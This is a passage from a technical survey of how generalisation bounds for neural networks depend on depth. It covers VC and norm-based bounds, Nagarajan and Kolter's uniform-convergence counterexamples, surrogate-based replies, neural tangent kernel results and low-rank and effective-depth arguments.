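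The labels are stored in the weights. A million labels are a million bits, and 1,000 weights of 1,000 bits each hold exactly that many. In general, if each of p weights has b bits, the network can compute at most 2^(pb) different functions, so its VC dimension is at most pb. Since a network cannot have more layers than parameters, the upper bound on the VC dimension means that fitting arbitrary labels on N points takes at least about √N parameters. A network that small needs about √N bits per weight. Neyshabur and colleagues likewise note that a VC dimension quadratic in the number of weights requires very high precision and vastly different magnitudes.

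A network with p ordinary 32-bit weights has VC dimension at most 32p, however many layers it has. For a million parameters, that limit is 32 million. The VC dimension can keep growing in proportion to the depth L without limit only if the precision of the weights also increases with L.

The digit-reading network also needs very large weights. To read the first digit, it must separate numbers just below one half from numbers just above it. These can differ by as little as 2^(−1000), so the weights must be about 2^1000. Later steps handle fewer digits and need smaller weights, but the product of the layers' norms over all thousand steps still exceeds 2^500,000. A limit on the norms excludes such networks, so the VC result does not show that norm-based bounds must grow with L.

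### Lower bounds for limited norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a lower bound for ReLU networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most M. If the inputs have length B and every hidden layer has at least two units, the Rademacher complexity is at least of order

BM/√n.

The proof shows that the class contains linear functions. One hidden unit computes σ(z) and another computes σ(−z), identity matrices copy both through any number of layers, and the last layer subtracts them to recover z. The identity has a spectral norm of 1, so the copying layers don't change the product of the spectral norms.

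This makes a product of norms generally unavoidable in a bound based only on the size of the weights. It provides little information about depth itself, because the networks in the proof compute linear functions. Ten layers, each with a norm of 2, can make the output 1,024 times larger, but a single layer with a norm of 1,024 can do the same and fits random signs equally well. The lower bound depends on the overall scale of the function. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky note that it does not reproduce the other terms of their upper bound, including the L^(3/2).

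An explicit factor that grows with L does appear if the chosen norm fails to control the scale. Suppose the limit applies to the length of each unit's weight vector separately. A unit that receives h equal inputs, each with weight 1/√h, has a weight vector of length 1 but multiplies the signal by √h. A layer of h such units passes h equal, larger signals to the next layer, which can amplify them again. Neyshabur and colleagues used this effect to prove a lower bound in which capacity at a fixed norm product grows by a factor of h^((L−2)/2). For ten layers of width 100, that factor is 10⁸. This exponential growth is real for the class, but it disappears when the limit applies to the Frobenius norm of the whole layer, which in this example is √h, the same as the amplification.

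Spectral norms do control the scale, but they leave another freedom. Golowich and colleagues take a first layer that is a diagonal matrix, so that each of h input directions has its own weight. A limit of 1 on the spectral norm allows all h weights to have size 1 at once, whereas a limit of 1 on the Frobenius norm would force them down to 1/√h. With training inputs spread evenly over the h directions, the network can match the random signs separately in each direction, and the lower bound becomes

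BM√h/√n.

The later layers only multiply by a number, so L does not appear in the bound. The construction needs an activation that outputs the largest entry of its input vector, so it doesn't apply to standard ReLU networks, where the activation acts on each entry separately. For two-layer ReLU networks, *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound with the same factor of √h. That bound fails for linear networks, so it reflects something that the ReLU adds.

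Golowich and colleagues prove in their preprint that bounds based on spectral norms must depend on width, though Sellke cites their work as proof that such bounds must depend on depth. A remark in the same preprint also rules out unlimited growth with L. If the product of spectral norms is M, the output can change at most M times as much as the input. The class of all functions with this property includes such networks of every depth, and its complexity is of order BM/n^(1/d), where d is the number of input coordinates. This bound doesn't depend on L, but it is useless as a guarantee for images, since n^(1/d) is about 1.004 for 50,000 examples and 3,072 coordinates.

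### The claim that exponential dependence is unavoidable

Neyshabur and colleagues wrote in 2015 that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable, even with a limit on the sum of all weight magnitudes. Two years later, Golowich and colleagues proved their √L bound. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they hold different quantities fixed.

The 2015 construction can fit any labels on m points with a margin of 1. It uses one hidden unit per point, a second layer that combines these units with weights of ±1, and a chain of single units with weight 1. The product M of the layers' Frobenius norms is of order m, up to a small factor that depends on the input dimension. The chain can have any length, so for a given M the number of points the network can fit doesn't depend on its depth L.

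The exponential appears when the limit applies to Q, the sum of all squared weights. If the layers have equal norms, M = (Q/L)^(L/2). The number of points that the network can label freely is of the same order. It grows exponentially with L as long as Q/L, the average squared norm of a layer, stays above a fixed number greater than 1, which requires Q to grow with depth. At a fixed Q, M eventually falls as layers are added, but the formula in the 2015 paper does not show this because it leaves out the division by L.

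The √L bound contains the same product M, so it also grows exponentially when M does. Golowich and colleagues removed only the additional factor of 2^L at a fixed M.

### The remaining gap

When the Frobenius norms are limited, ultra-thin networks, which compute a single ReLU unit at every depth, are enough to prove a lower bound for ordinary ReLU networks. Suppose the n training inputs have length B and are at right angles to one another. The best weight vector points along the sum of the inputs with plus signs. Its match with the signs is BM times the square root of the number of plus signs, divided by n, which averages about 0.71 · BM/√n for any depth L.

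Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, give upper and lower bounds for networks with a limit on the sum of absolute weights into each unit. Their lower bound uses the same pair of units, σ(z) and σ(−z), as the spectral lower bound, and again the identity layers do not increase the norm product. The table compares the two classes for a norm product of 1, with every value multiplied by √n. The first row assumes inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the second assumes 3,072 input coordinates that are all ±1.

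| Limit on | Lower bound at any depth | Upper bound, L = 10 | Upper bound, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norms | 0.71 | 4.7 | 12.8 |
| Absolute weights into each unit | 0.35 | 6.0 | 14.7 |

For Frobenius norms, the true complexity on these inputs is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 7 at ten layers and 18 at a hundred. No lower bound that grows with L at a fixed norm product seems to exist for either class. Sellke removed the √L from the Frobenius upper bound at the usual rate of 1/√n, but only for layers that also have spectral limits well below their Frobenius limits. With Frobenius limits alone, that bound still grows as √L. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview, still gives a factor of √(L + ln(d+1)) for networks with limited norms. Even less is certain for smooth activations, because the general lower bound of Maiale and colleagues falls as 1/n rather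 than 1/√n.

The factor √L cannot be right for arbitrarily deep networks. No output is longer than BM, so the complexity is at most BM and must stop growing as √L/√n by the time L is of order n. The rank-1 argument of Golowich and colleagues gives a bound without L that shrinks as n^(−1/4), provided the product of spectral norms isn't too small. Networks whose product is below M/√n have outputs shorter than BM/√n, so they add at most about that much to the complexity. Up to logarithms, the complexity of the whole class is therefore at most BM/n^(1/4), so for large n the √L growth must end earlier, at around √n layers.

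Below that depth, either answer is still possible. The rank-1 argument suggests that extra layers can do little at a fixed Frobenius product, since almost all of them must collapse their input to nearly one direction. Much of the √L is therefore probably an artefact, but Sellke's argument, which keeps the 1/√n rate, does not remove it for such layers.

### From the class to a trained network

Training may never reach the weights these lower bounds rely on. The digit-reading network is an extreme case, because it uses a weight of 2^1000, which a standard 32-bit number cannot store. Its million data points were also placed on a grid so that the network could look up each label by column and row, and a set of photographs isn't arranged this way.

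A class can also be so large that extra depth no longer affects the worst case. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky call any analysis that only counts possible labellings "doomed" for networks that can fit every labelling of their training set, since the set of all functions produces the same labellings. If a ten-layer network can already fit any labels on its 50,000 training images, the Rademacher complexity of its ±1 predictions is 1. A hundred-layer network may have a much larger VC dimension, but its Rademacher complexity cannot exceed 1. The worst-case guarantee is therefore equally vacuous at both depths, even if one of the trained networks predicts new images much better than the other.

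*The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that a VC guarantee can be non-vacuous only if the number of examples grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. For a million parameters and ten layers, pL is ten million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the growth of the VC dimension with L then affects the guarantee only for training sets of about ten million examples or more.

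## Arguments that bounds over a whole class cannot track trained networks

A bound can exclude weights that training never reaches by applying uniform convergence only to the networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that even this can give a nearly useless guarantee for a classifier that is almost always right. They began with an experiment in which norm-based bounds rose with the number of training examples n while test error fell.

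### Bounds that rise with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with L = 5 and h = 1,024 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used SGD with one example per step and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This stopping rule keeps the margin and the training error about the same for every n, so the bounds can be compared.

They computed the spectral-norm bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, leaving out logarithms. The table shows how these bounds and the test error changed with n. The second row is for training with 32 examples per step, and the third is for a network with one very wide hidden layer.

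| Network | Bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| L = 5, one example per step | at least n^0.68 | n^(−0.43) |
| L = 5, 32 examples per step | n^(−0.23) | n^(−0.44) |
| L = 2, h = 50,000 | n^(−0.07) at best | n^(−0.35) |

In the first row, 16 times as many examples cut the test error to less than a third but make the bounds more than six times larger. Both bounds have √n in the denominator, so their numerators must grow faster than √n. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The VC bound contains no measured norms and shrinks as 1/√n, so it has the right trend in n, but it is vacuous for networks of this size.

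Changing the margin does not remove the problem. With γ set to the median training margin, the bounds still grew as n^0.48, and this choice counts half of the training examples as errors. Norms also grew with n under the squared loss, so the growth is not specific to the usual classification loss, which favours ever larger weights.

Centring the class on a better point than the initial weights might have made it smaller. To test this, Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same initial weights on separate samples. The distance between the trained weights grew with n at a similar rate to their distance from the initial weights, so no fixed centre could be close to both.

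### A linear classifier with a nearly vacuous bound

The theoretical example is a linear classifier, a network with L = 1. Each input consists of a signal 2yu and a noise vector z. Here y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The vector z has D independent Gaussian entries of variance 32/D. The noise has squared length of about 32 and carries no information about the label.

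Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y times the score. The weights on the signal become w₁ = 2nu, and those on the noise become w₂ = Σ y_i z_i. For any input, the label times the score is then

4 + y(w₂·z),

and the classifier is right when this is positive.

On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, which adds ‖z_i‖² ≈ 32, for a total of about 36. On a new example, z is unrelated to w₂, so the second term has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is 1 if D = 1,024n. A mistake then requires a deviation of four standard deviations, so the test error is about 0.003%. The classifier has memorised the training noise, but this almost never changes its prediction on a new example.

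Reversing every noise vector in the training set S, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a new set S′. The memorised term changes sign, so the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28 and the classifier is wrong on every example in S′.

A uniform convergence guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ may fail on a share δ of all possible training sets, and the smallest usable class contains only the classifiers learned from the remaining sets. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ is exactly as likely a training set as S. For δ below 1/4, Nagarajan and Kolter show that some pair S and S′ must both remain. The class then includes the classifier learned from S, and the guarantee must hold for that classifier on S′, where its error is 1. If its test error is ε, the bound must be at least 1 − ε, or 0.99997 with the numbers above.

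S′ is a very unusual sample for this one classifier, but that does not solve the problem. Each classifier has its own bad sample, and a proof may ignore only a single share δ of samples for the whole class.

The usual norm bound fails here in the same way as in the digits experiment. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36. Twice the Rademacher complexity divided by the margin is about 1.9 for every n, because the norm's growth cancels the √n in the denominator. Under the theorem, even a better description of the learned weights could not make a bound of this type work.

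Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As n rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives an equally likely sample. The trained network misclassified every point in this new sample. Its decision boundary bulged around each training point but ran between the spheres almost everywhere else.

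They conjecture that SGD generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one. The evidence is limited because the effect depends on the task. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified the moved points correctly too, and the proof no longer applied.

### Which bounds the argument covers

The example relies on a training error far above the test error, which is harmless. Uniform convergence limits the difference in both directions, so it must cover this case. A bound that limited only how far test error can exceed training error would avoid this problem. In the linear example, that excess is at most ε for every classifier in the class, since none has a test error above ε. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this exception, but they knew of no simple way to make the existing tools one-sided.

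VC, Rademacher and covering-number bounds limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually written in one direction, but the binary KL divergence on their left-hand side is large whenever training and test error differ much, whichever is greater. Nagarajan and Kolter use this to extend their argument to two ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound into a guarantee for the trained network itself.

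In the linear example, bounds that use a margin lemma, such as the one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, must be at least about 1 − 3.5ε. For bounds that add a separate term for removing the noise, including Nagarajan and Kolter's, the proven minimum is only about 0.22. This result is weaker because a bound of 0.22 on an error rate is not vacuous, though it is still thousands of times the true error.

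The argument does not cover PAC-Bayes bounds on the noisy network, such as those of Dziugaite and Roy, or the bound of Arora and colleagues on a compressed network. Noise and compression may suppress the memorised part of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which is common in practice.

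### Replies that use a surrogate classifier

Setting w₂ to zero in the linear example gives a classifier with few parameters, a small bound and almost the same predictions. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build a general method on such substitutes, which they call surrogates. On average over training sets, the generalisation gap of the trained classifier is the sum of three terms:

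- the test error of the trained classifier minus that of the surrogate
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate
- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained classifier.

Only the surrogate's own gap requires uniform convergence. The other two terms need some other argument, which can use facts about the particular learner.

In their main classification example, inputs are strings of bits, and the learner is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs. Test error is negligible, but any uniform bound on the learner's outputs is close to 1, for the same reason as before. Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by redrawing the first k bits of every training input at random for each new prediction. This spreads each mistake over 2^k inputs, so the surrogate is rarely wrong on the opposites of the training inputs, and uniform convergence works for it. With 100-bit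 inputs and 50,000 examples, their bound on the average gap is 0.71 for k = 20 and about 0.0006 for k = 30.

The paper treats linear regression with more parameters than examples in a similar way. The trained model fits noisy labels exactly, and the surrogate is the model the same procedure would produce from noise-free labels. A correction now restricts this result to conditions under which Bartlett and others had already proved that the trained model predicts well.

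The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be one step in a successful proof. It does not contradict the 2019 theorem, because the original classifiers still have no useful uniform bound. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that such results need a surrogate or a restricted problem. The choice of surrogate matters because, as Negrea and colleagues note, the three terms reduce to a tautology if the surrogate keeps no information about the training data. For a deep network, nobody knows in advance which part of the weights is harmless memorisation.

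*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) avoids this difficulty by training a surrogate model and measuring how often it disagrees with the network on new, unlabelled inputs. If the surrogate errs on at most 5% of inputs and the two disagree on at most 3%, the network errs on at most 8%. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for unmodified networks, including an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the language model GPT-2 on product reviews.

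The complexity of the original network does not appear in the bound. Depth can affect the bound only by making the network harder to imitate with a model that has a good guarantee. But much of the bound's strength comes from checking how often the two models agree on fresh data, so it explains little about why the original network generalises.

### Limits on any estimate of test error

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on uniform convergence. It applies to every formula that estimates test error from the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class. If the class has VC dimension V and n is at most V/2, then for about half of all combinations of learner and labelling in their construction, the estimate is wrong by at least about

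(V − n)/(4V),

which is 1/8 when n = V/2.

Suppose the class can label V points in every possible way, and the true labels are chosen at random. One learner happens to return the true labelling and has a test error of 0. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the training data and gets about half of the unseen points wrong, so its test error is at least 1/4 at n = V/2. Either learner could have returned the same function from the same training set. A formula that depends only on the function and the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it is off by at least 1/8 in one of them.

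Knowing the learner helps in estimating its test error, but does not always make the estimate accurate. Gastpar and colleagues consider labels that record whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a bit string is odd. Any two such rules disagree on half of all inputs, so a learner that returns one of them has a test error of either 0 or 0.5. Suppose the learner prefers some of these rules whenever they fit the data. The data often fit both a preferred rule and another one, so they are not enough to determine which is true. Even with a full description of the learner, every estimate of the test error is then off by at least 0.25 with probability 0.14 or more.

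These theorems concern bounds meant to be tight for every distribution. They do not show that a given bound is loose for networks trained on correctly labelled photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably disagree about how far the results apply, and recommend that a bound state which distributions or learners it is meant for. In the follow-up *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that learners whose loss is stable enough have tight bounds, and that some kinds of preference make a learner too unstable to have one.

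Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider it unclear whether uniform-convergence guarantees against overfitting apply to practical networks. They list the work of Nagarajan and Kolter and of Gastpar and colleagues as evidence against this, and the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy, among others, as evidence for it.

### Consequences for the depth trend

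A bound that rises with depth L is not by itself evidence that deeper networks overfit, since bounds of the same kind rose with the number of training examples n while test error fell. These bounds can also move in the opposite direction to test error as batch size changes. At n = 16,384, Nagarajan and Kolter found that larger batches cut the bounds by about a factor of 100, while test error rose slightly.

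The trends in n and L are linked because the norm product has one factor per layer. If every spectral norm grew as n^0.2, the product would grow as n for five layers and as n² for ten. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behaved better in shallower networks. At the rates in the table, training on 16 times as many examples multiplies the ratio of the five-layer network's bound to the two-layer network's by about eight. Over the same range, the five-layer network's test error fell slightly faster than the two-layer network's. Some of the penalty for depth in these bounds therefore depends on the amount of data and does not correspond to any measured overfitting. The comparison is rough, though, because the two-layer network was also about 50 times wider.

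None of this shows that the depth trend is wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter did not compare generalisation gaps across depths with width and data held fixed, and deeper networks could have larger gaps even if the bounds exaggerate the difference. Their theorem also concerns how large a bound is, not how it ranks networks. Bounds of 50, 100 and 200 are all vacuous but could still rank three networks correctly by their gaps.

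The failures do not require depth either. The linear example has one layer and the sphere example has two, so removing a factor of √L or L^(3/2) from a theorem would not prevent them. In Gastpar and colleagues' result, depth matters only through the VC dimension V, and its effect soon levels off. If ten times as many layers raise V from 2n to 20n, the minimum error of the estimate rises from 0.125 to about 0.24, and more depth cannot raise it above 0.25.

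## Theory of what training finds as networks get deeper

A guarantee for gradient descent can use facts about training that a guarantee for a whole class leaves out. For example, gradient descent can fit the training data in a very wide network while moving each weight only slightly, and near its starting point the network is almost linear in its weights. In this linear model, each input's feature vector is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights at initialisation. These features stay fixed, and training only learns how to combine them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other.

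### Gradient descent near initialisation

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* proves a bound of this kind for inputs of length 1 and two labels. It assumes that some combination of the features, with coefficients of total length 1, separates the labels of the training data with a margin of at least γ. The width must be at least of order n³L¹⁶d/γ⁸, where d is the number of input coordinates. The loss on new data, averaged over the steps of training, is then at most of order

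L⁶ / (nγ²),

up to logarithms.

The proof avoids the factor C^L of earlier work, where C is a constant, because random initial weights roughly preserve the length of the signal at any fixed input. It applies this fact to a fine grid of inputs and uses the crude factor C^L only to set the grid's spacing. The grid has about (C^L√h)^d points, but the required width depends only on the logarithm of that number, which is linear in L, so the width grows polynomially with L rather than exponentially.

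The remaining L⁶ may also be loose. In this proof, the Rademacher complexity of the region that training explores has no explicit factor of L, and all six powers of L come from upper bounds on the largest loss at any single input. The paper's experiments use only two-layer networks, so they do not test the dependence on depth. The required width is also far larger than in practice. With n = 50,000, L = 10 and γ = 1, it exceeds 10³⁰ even without the factor d.

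The bound also depends on depth through γ, which the theorem treats as given. The paper pairs up the units of the last hidden layer so that their outputs cancel at initialization. This makes the gradient zero in all earlier layers, so only the last hidden layer supplies features. Plain ReLU layers make these features increasingly similar for different inputs as depth grows. If the training data contain two inputs at right angles with opposite labels, γ is at most about 0.4 with ten layers and 0.13 with a hundred. For large L, 1/γ² grows at least in proportion to L, and the whole bound grows at least as fast as L⁷.

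Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, treat regression with squared loss. They assume that the activation and its first two derivatives are bounded, which covers the sigmoid but not the ReLU. A number β measures how smooth the target function is relative to the kernel, and a number ν between 0 and 1 measures how many directions the kernel uses. If 2β + ν > 1, the expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible value by at most about

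C^(L·max(β,1)) · n^(−2β/(2β+ν)).

This rate in n is minimax-optimal, meaning no method can guarantee a faster one under the same conditions. The width must be at least of order C^L · d · n^((2β+4)/(2β+ν)), and slightly more for SGD.

Both the error bound and the required width still grow exponentially with depth. The step size must also shrink as C^(−L), which forces the number of examples n to be at least of order C^(L(2β+ν)). With β = 1/2, ν = 1 and C = 2, a ten-layer network needs about a million examples before the theorem applies, and a twenty-layer network needs about 10¹². The exponential dependence comes from bounding, layer by layer, how much the network's derivatives can change, and Zhou and colleagues leave improving it to future work. Neither paper has a lower bound that grows with L, so neither shows that gradient descent generalises worse in deeper networks.

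### Low-rank solutions

Depth can also push training towards simpler functions. Deep linear networks, which multiply L matrices with no ReLU between them, are the clearest case, because they compute only linear functions at any depth. If the layers start out aligned, each independent direction of the product evolves separately. Let a be the current strength of a direction, s its strength in the data, and suppose that a is the product of L equal weights. With very small steps on the loss (s − a)²/2, training follows

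da/dt = L · a^(2−2/L) · (s − a).

The power of a makes weak directions grow slowly, especially in deeper networks. Suppose one direction has s = 1 and another has s = 0.2, and both start at a = 0.001. When the strong direction reaches 0.99, the weak one has grown to about 0.0095 with two layers but only 0.0013 with ten. Stopping then gives a product close to rank 1, which helps if the weak direction is noise but underfits if it is signal. If the data determine both directions, longer training eventually fits both, so depth delays the fitting of noise but doesn't prevent it.

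Weight decay makes the preference for low rank permanent. If L weights have a positive product a, the smallest possible sum of their squares is L·a^(2/L). As L grows, a^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive a, so the total penalty divided by L approaches the number of directions in use, which is the rank.

Suppose training minimises the squared error (s − a)² plus 0.01 times this penalty. A two-layer network keeps both directions, with s = 1 and s = 0.2. At ten layers, keeping the weak direction would add about 0.07 to the penalty term and reduce the error by at most 0.04, so the best solution drops it. Beyond a hundred layers, keeping even the strong direction would increase the penalty term by more than it reduces the error, so the best solution is zero everywhere. Increasing depth at a fixed strength of weight decay therefore removes noise first and then signal.

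These statements about weight decay concern the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. With more than two layers, zero is always a local minimum, so a network that starts with very small weights can get stuck there. Gradient descent may not be the only source of the bias towards simple solutions, since randomly drawn solutions in matrix factorisation also generalised better with depth.

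A comparison of norms gives a similar result for ReLU networks with one output. Among networks of depth L that reach a margin of 1 on training inputs of length at most 1, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights has layers of equal Frobenius norm, since otherwise rescaling them would reduce the sum. Suppose a three-layer network with a Frobenius norm of 10 in each layer also reaches this margin. Passing its output through pairs of units, one for positive values and one for negative, extends it to depth L by adding layers of Frobenius norm √2.

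The smallest network's norm product is at most that of this extension, and its spectral norms must multiply to at least 1 to reach the margin. The geometric mean of its layers' stable ranks is therefore at most 2 · 250,000^(1/L), which is about 7 with ten layers and 2.3 with a hundred. This bound does not meet the condition for the rank-1 argument of Golowich and colleagues, because the Frobenius product can still grow as 2^(L/2) when every layer has a stable rank of 2.

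Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite several papers from the same year that report that gradient training is biased towards low-rank weight matrices. They add that it is unclear how to turn this bias into a non-vacuous bound.

### Effective depth

Their own work measures simplicity by the number of layers a network needs to separate the classes. At each layer, they average the feature vectors of each class and assign every training example to the class with the nearest average. The effective depth is the first layer at which this rule misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the training examples.

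In convolutional networks with eight or more layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD and weight decay, the rule was almost 100% accurate on the training data from the eighth layer upwards. Effective depth also changed little with L on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. Galanti and colleagues call this the minimal depth hypothesis. They found it experimentally and leave open the mathematical conditions under which it holds.

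Random labels increased the effective depth, from 5 to 10 in a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits when 2% of the labels were random (ε = 0.01). In the last hidden layer, the classes became separable with or without random labels. This clustering of each class around its average is part of neural collapse, and its presence in the last layer does not indicate good generalisation.

The theorem of Galanti and colleagues uses this difference. One splits the data into two halves, trains on the first half and guesses a test error p. Let D(p) be the smallest depth at which any network of the given width can separate the classes when a share p of the labels in the second half are wrong. The expected test error is then at most

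(probability that the effective depth is at least D(p)) + (1 + α)p + failure terms,

where α is a small allowance. If the network made many more mistakes than p on the second half, its own predictions there would amount to a labelling with that many errors. Separating the classes under such a labelling should take at least D(p) layers, so a smaller effective depth suggests that the network makes fewer mistakes.

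The argument needs two assumptions. The network's mistakes must be spread evenly over examples and wrong labels, with the same number of mistakes for every initialisation, and increasing the number of random labels must never reduce the depth required. The failure terms are the probabilities that these assumptions do not hold. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may violate the first assumption.

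On handwritten digits, the bound was 0.1 with 10, 12 and 15 layers, while the test error was about 0.007. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 0.66 with 16 and 18 layers and 0.53 with 20, while the test error stayed near 0.27. The bound depends strongly on the guess p. For the ten-layer digits network, it is 0.1 with p = 0.1 but 1.05 with p = 0.05.

These figures depend on an estimate of D(p), which is a minimum over all possible weights. Training can only show that a depth is sufficient, since a failed attempt does not prove that a smaller depth is insufficient. An estimate based on trained networks can therefore be too high, which would make the bound too low. The method also requires narrow networks, since a wide network may fit random labels with few layers. The bound stays flat in L only where the minimal depth hypothesis holds. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) discusses the bound as a possible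 explanation of why collapse also occurs with random labels.

*On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) reaches a related conclusion without using random labels. In its bound, the terms for layers with collapsed features almost disappear, so the network counts as shallower than it is. The bound still contains a factor of C^L, which the paper conjectures is an artefact of the proof, like the 2^L factor that Golowich and colleagues removed.

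### Kernels that lose information about the input

The kernel of a very deep network shows a different danger. For a plain ReLU network of infinite width, with the usual scaling and no biases, each layer changes the correlation ρ between two inputs to

[ √(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) · ρ ] / π.

Two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one layer and 0.87 after ten. The angle between them after k layers is about 3π/k for large k, so all inputs eventually point in nearly the same direction.

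Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, calculated how this affects the NTK. The kernel has one term per layer. In a network with L layers, the term for layer k is proportional to the product, over the later layers, of the share of units that are on for both inputs. This product is about (k/L)³, and its average over all layers approaches 1/4 as L grows. If the kernel is scaled to 1 for identical inputs, it therefore tends to 1/4 for any two different inputs, however similar.

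A network with this limiting kernel can fit its training data perfectly. But a new input is equally similar to every training example, so its predicted value is the sum of the training labels, each +1 or −1, divided by n + 3. Every new input therefore receives the label of the larger class. If the two classes are equally common, the output is 0, which doesn't indicate either class.

With balanced classes, the training error is then 0 and the test error is no better than guessing, a gap of 50 percentage points. The network fails because the kernel no longer contains information about which training examples resemble the new input, not because of overfitting. Adding a penalty that loosens the fit to the training data would not improve the predictions, because the output for new inputs would still be exactly 0.

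In this case, a bound that grows with depth corresponds to a real failure. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* cites an older NTK bound of order L·√(yᵀH⁻¹y/n), where y is the vector of labels and H contains the kernel values for the training inputs. With the limiting kernel, the bound grows at least as fast as √L for every balanced set of labels, whether correct or random.

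Huang and colleagues tested kernels of up to 2,000 layers on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every kernel fitted the training data perfectly. With 200 training examples, plain kernels with 1,000 or more layers were about as accurate as guessing. These are calculations for infinitely wide networks, so they don't show how finite trained networks behave at such depths.

Residual connections can prevent the collapse. Huang and colleagues studied networks of L layers in which each layer adds a correction scaled by 1/L to its input. Each layer changes the correlation by about 1/L², so all L layers together change it by only about 1/L. The limiting kernel is the same as for a network with a single residual layer. For input correlations of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, it is about −0.03, 0.16 and 0.47, whereas the limiting kernel of a plain network is 1/4 for all three. Test accuracy in their experiments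 hardly changed with depth.

The result depends on scaling down the corrections. If they keep their full size, the same calculation gives 1/4 again, although the network needs about twice as many layers to bring two inputs equally close together. The result also implies no benefit from depth, but Huang and colleagues note that practical ResNets often improve with more layers.

### Depth that grows with the data

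The collapse is slower for inputs that start close together. In a plain network, a small angle θ between two inputs halves after about 3π/θ layers, which is 94 layers for an angle of 0.1 radians and about 940 for 0.01. With more training data, a new input usually has closer neighbours, so a deeper network can still distinguish the examples near that input from the rest.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for infinitely wide ReLU networks. The output stays stable and still depends on the input if training stops early enough and the depth is at most of order 1/√(1 − ρ) for some pair of training inputs, where ρ is their correlation after the first step of the kernel calculation. The theorem does not give a test error.

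St-Arnaud and colleagues also mention a 2021 result by Bietti and Bach that ReLU kernels of all finite depths can represent the same functions when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. The information disappears only as depth goes to infinity with the number of examples fixed, although a deep kernel can come close to that limit.

Initialisation determines which kind of failure occurs. *Order and Chaos* (2019) distinguishes an ordered phase, in which layers make all inputs alike, from a chaotic phase, in which they drive similar inputs apart. The plain ReLU network without biases lies on the border between the two. The table shows what happens at infinite width as L grows, with the kernel scaled to 1 for identical inputs.

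| Network | Kernel for two different inputs | Fit to training data | Output for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase | 1 | very slow | nearly constant |
| Chaotic phase | 0 | fast | 0 |
| Plain ReLU, no biases | 1/4 | possible | average training label |
| ResNet, corrections scaled by 1/L | depends on the angle | possible | depends on the input |

*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in the chaotic phase, the outputs for new inputs approach 0 exponentially fast with depth. This produces a large gap between training and test error. Networks in the ordered phase are instead hard to train. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports that most finite 20-layer networks in this phase could not reach a low training loss. Their test error is also high, but the gap can be small.

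### Which infinitely deep classifiers are consistent

Classification depends only on the sign of the output, which can be right even when the output is very close to 0. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) used this in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* to determine when an infinitely wide and deep classifier is consistent, meaning that its test error approaches the lowest possible value as n grows. They let the width go to infinity first and then the depth.

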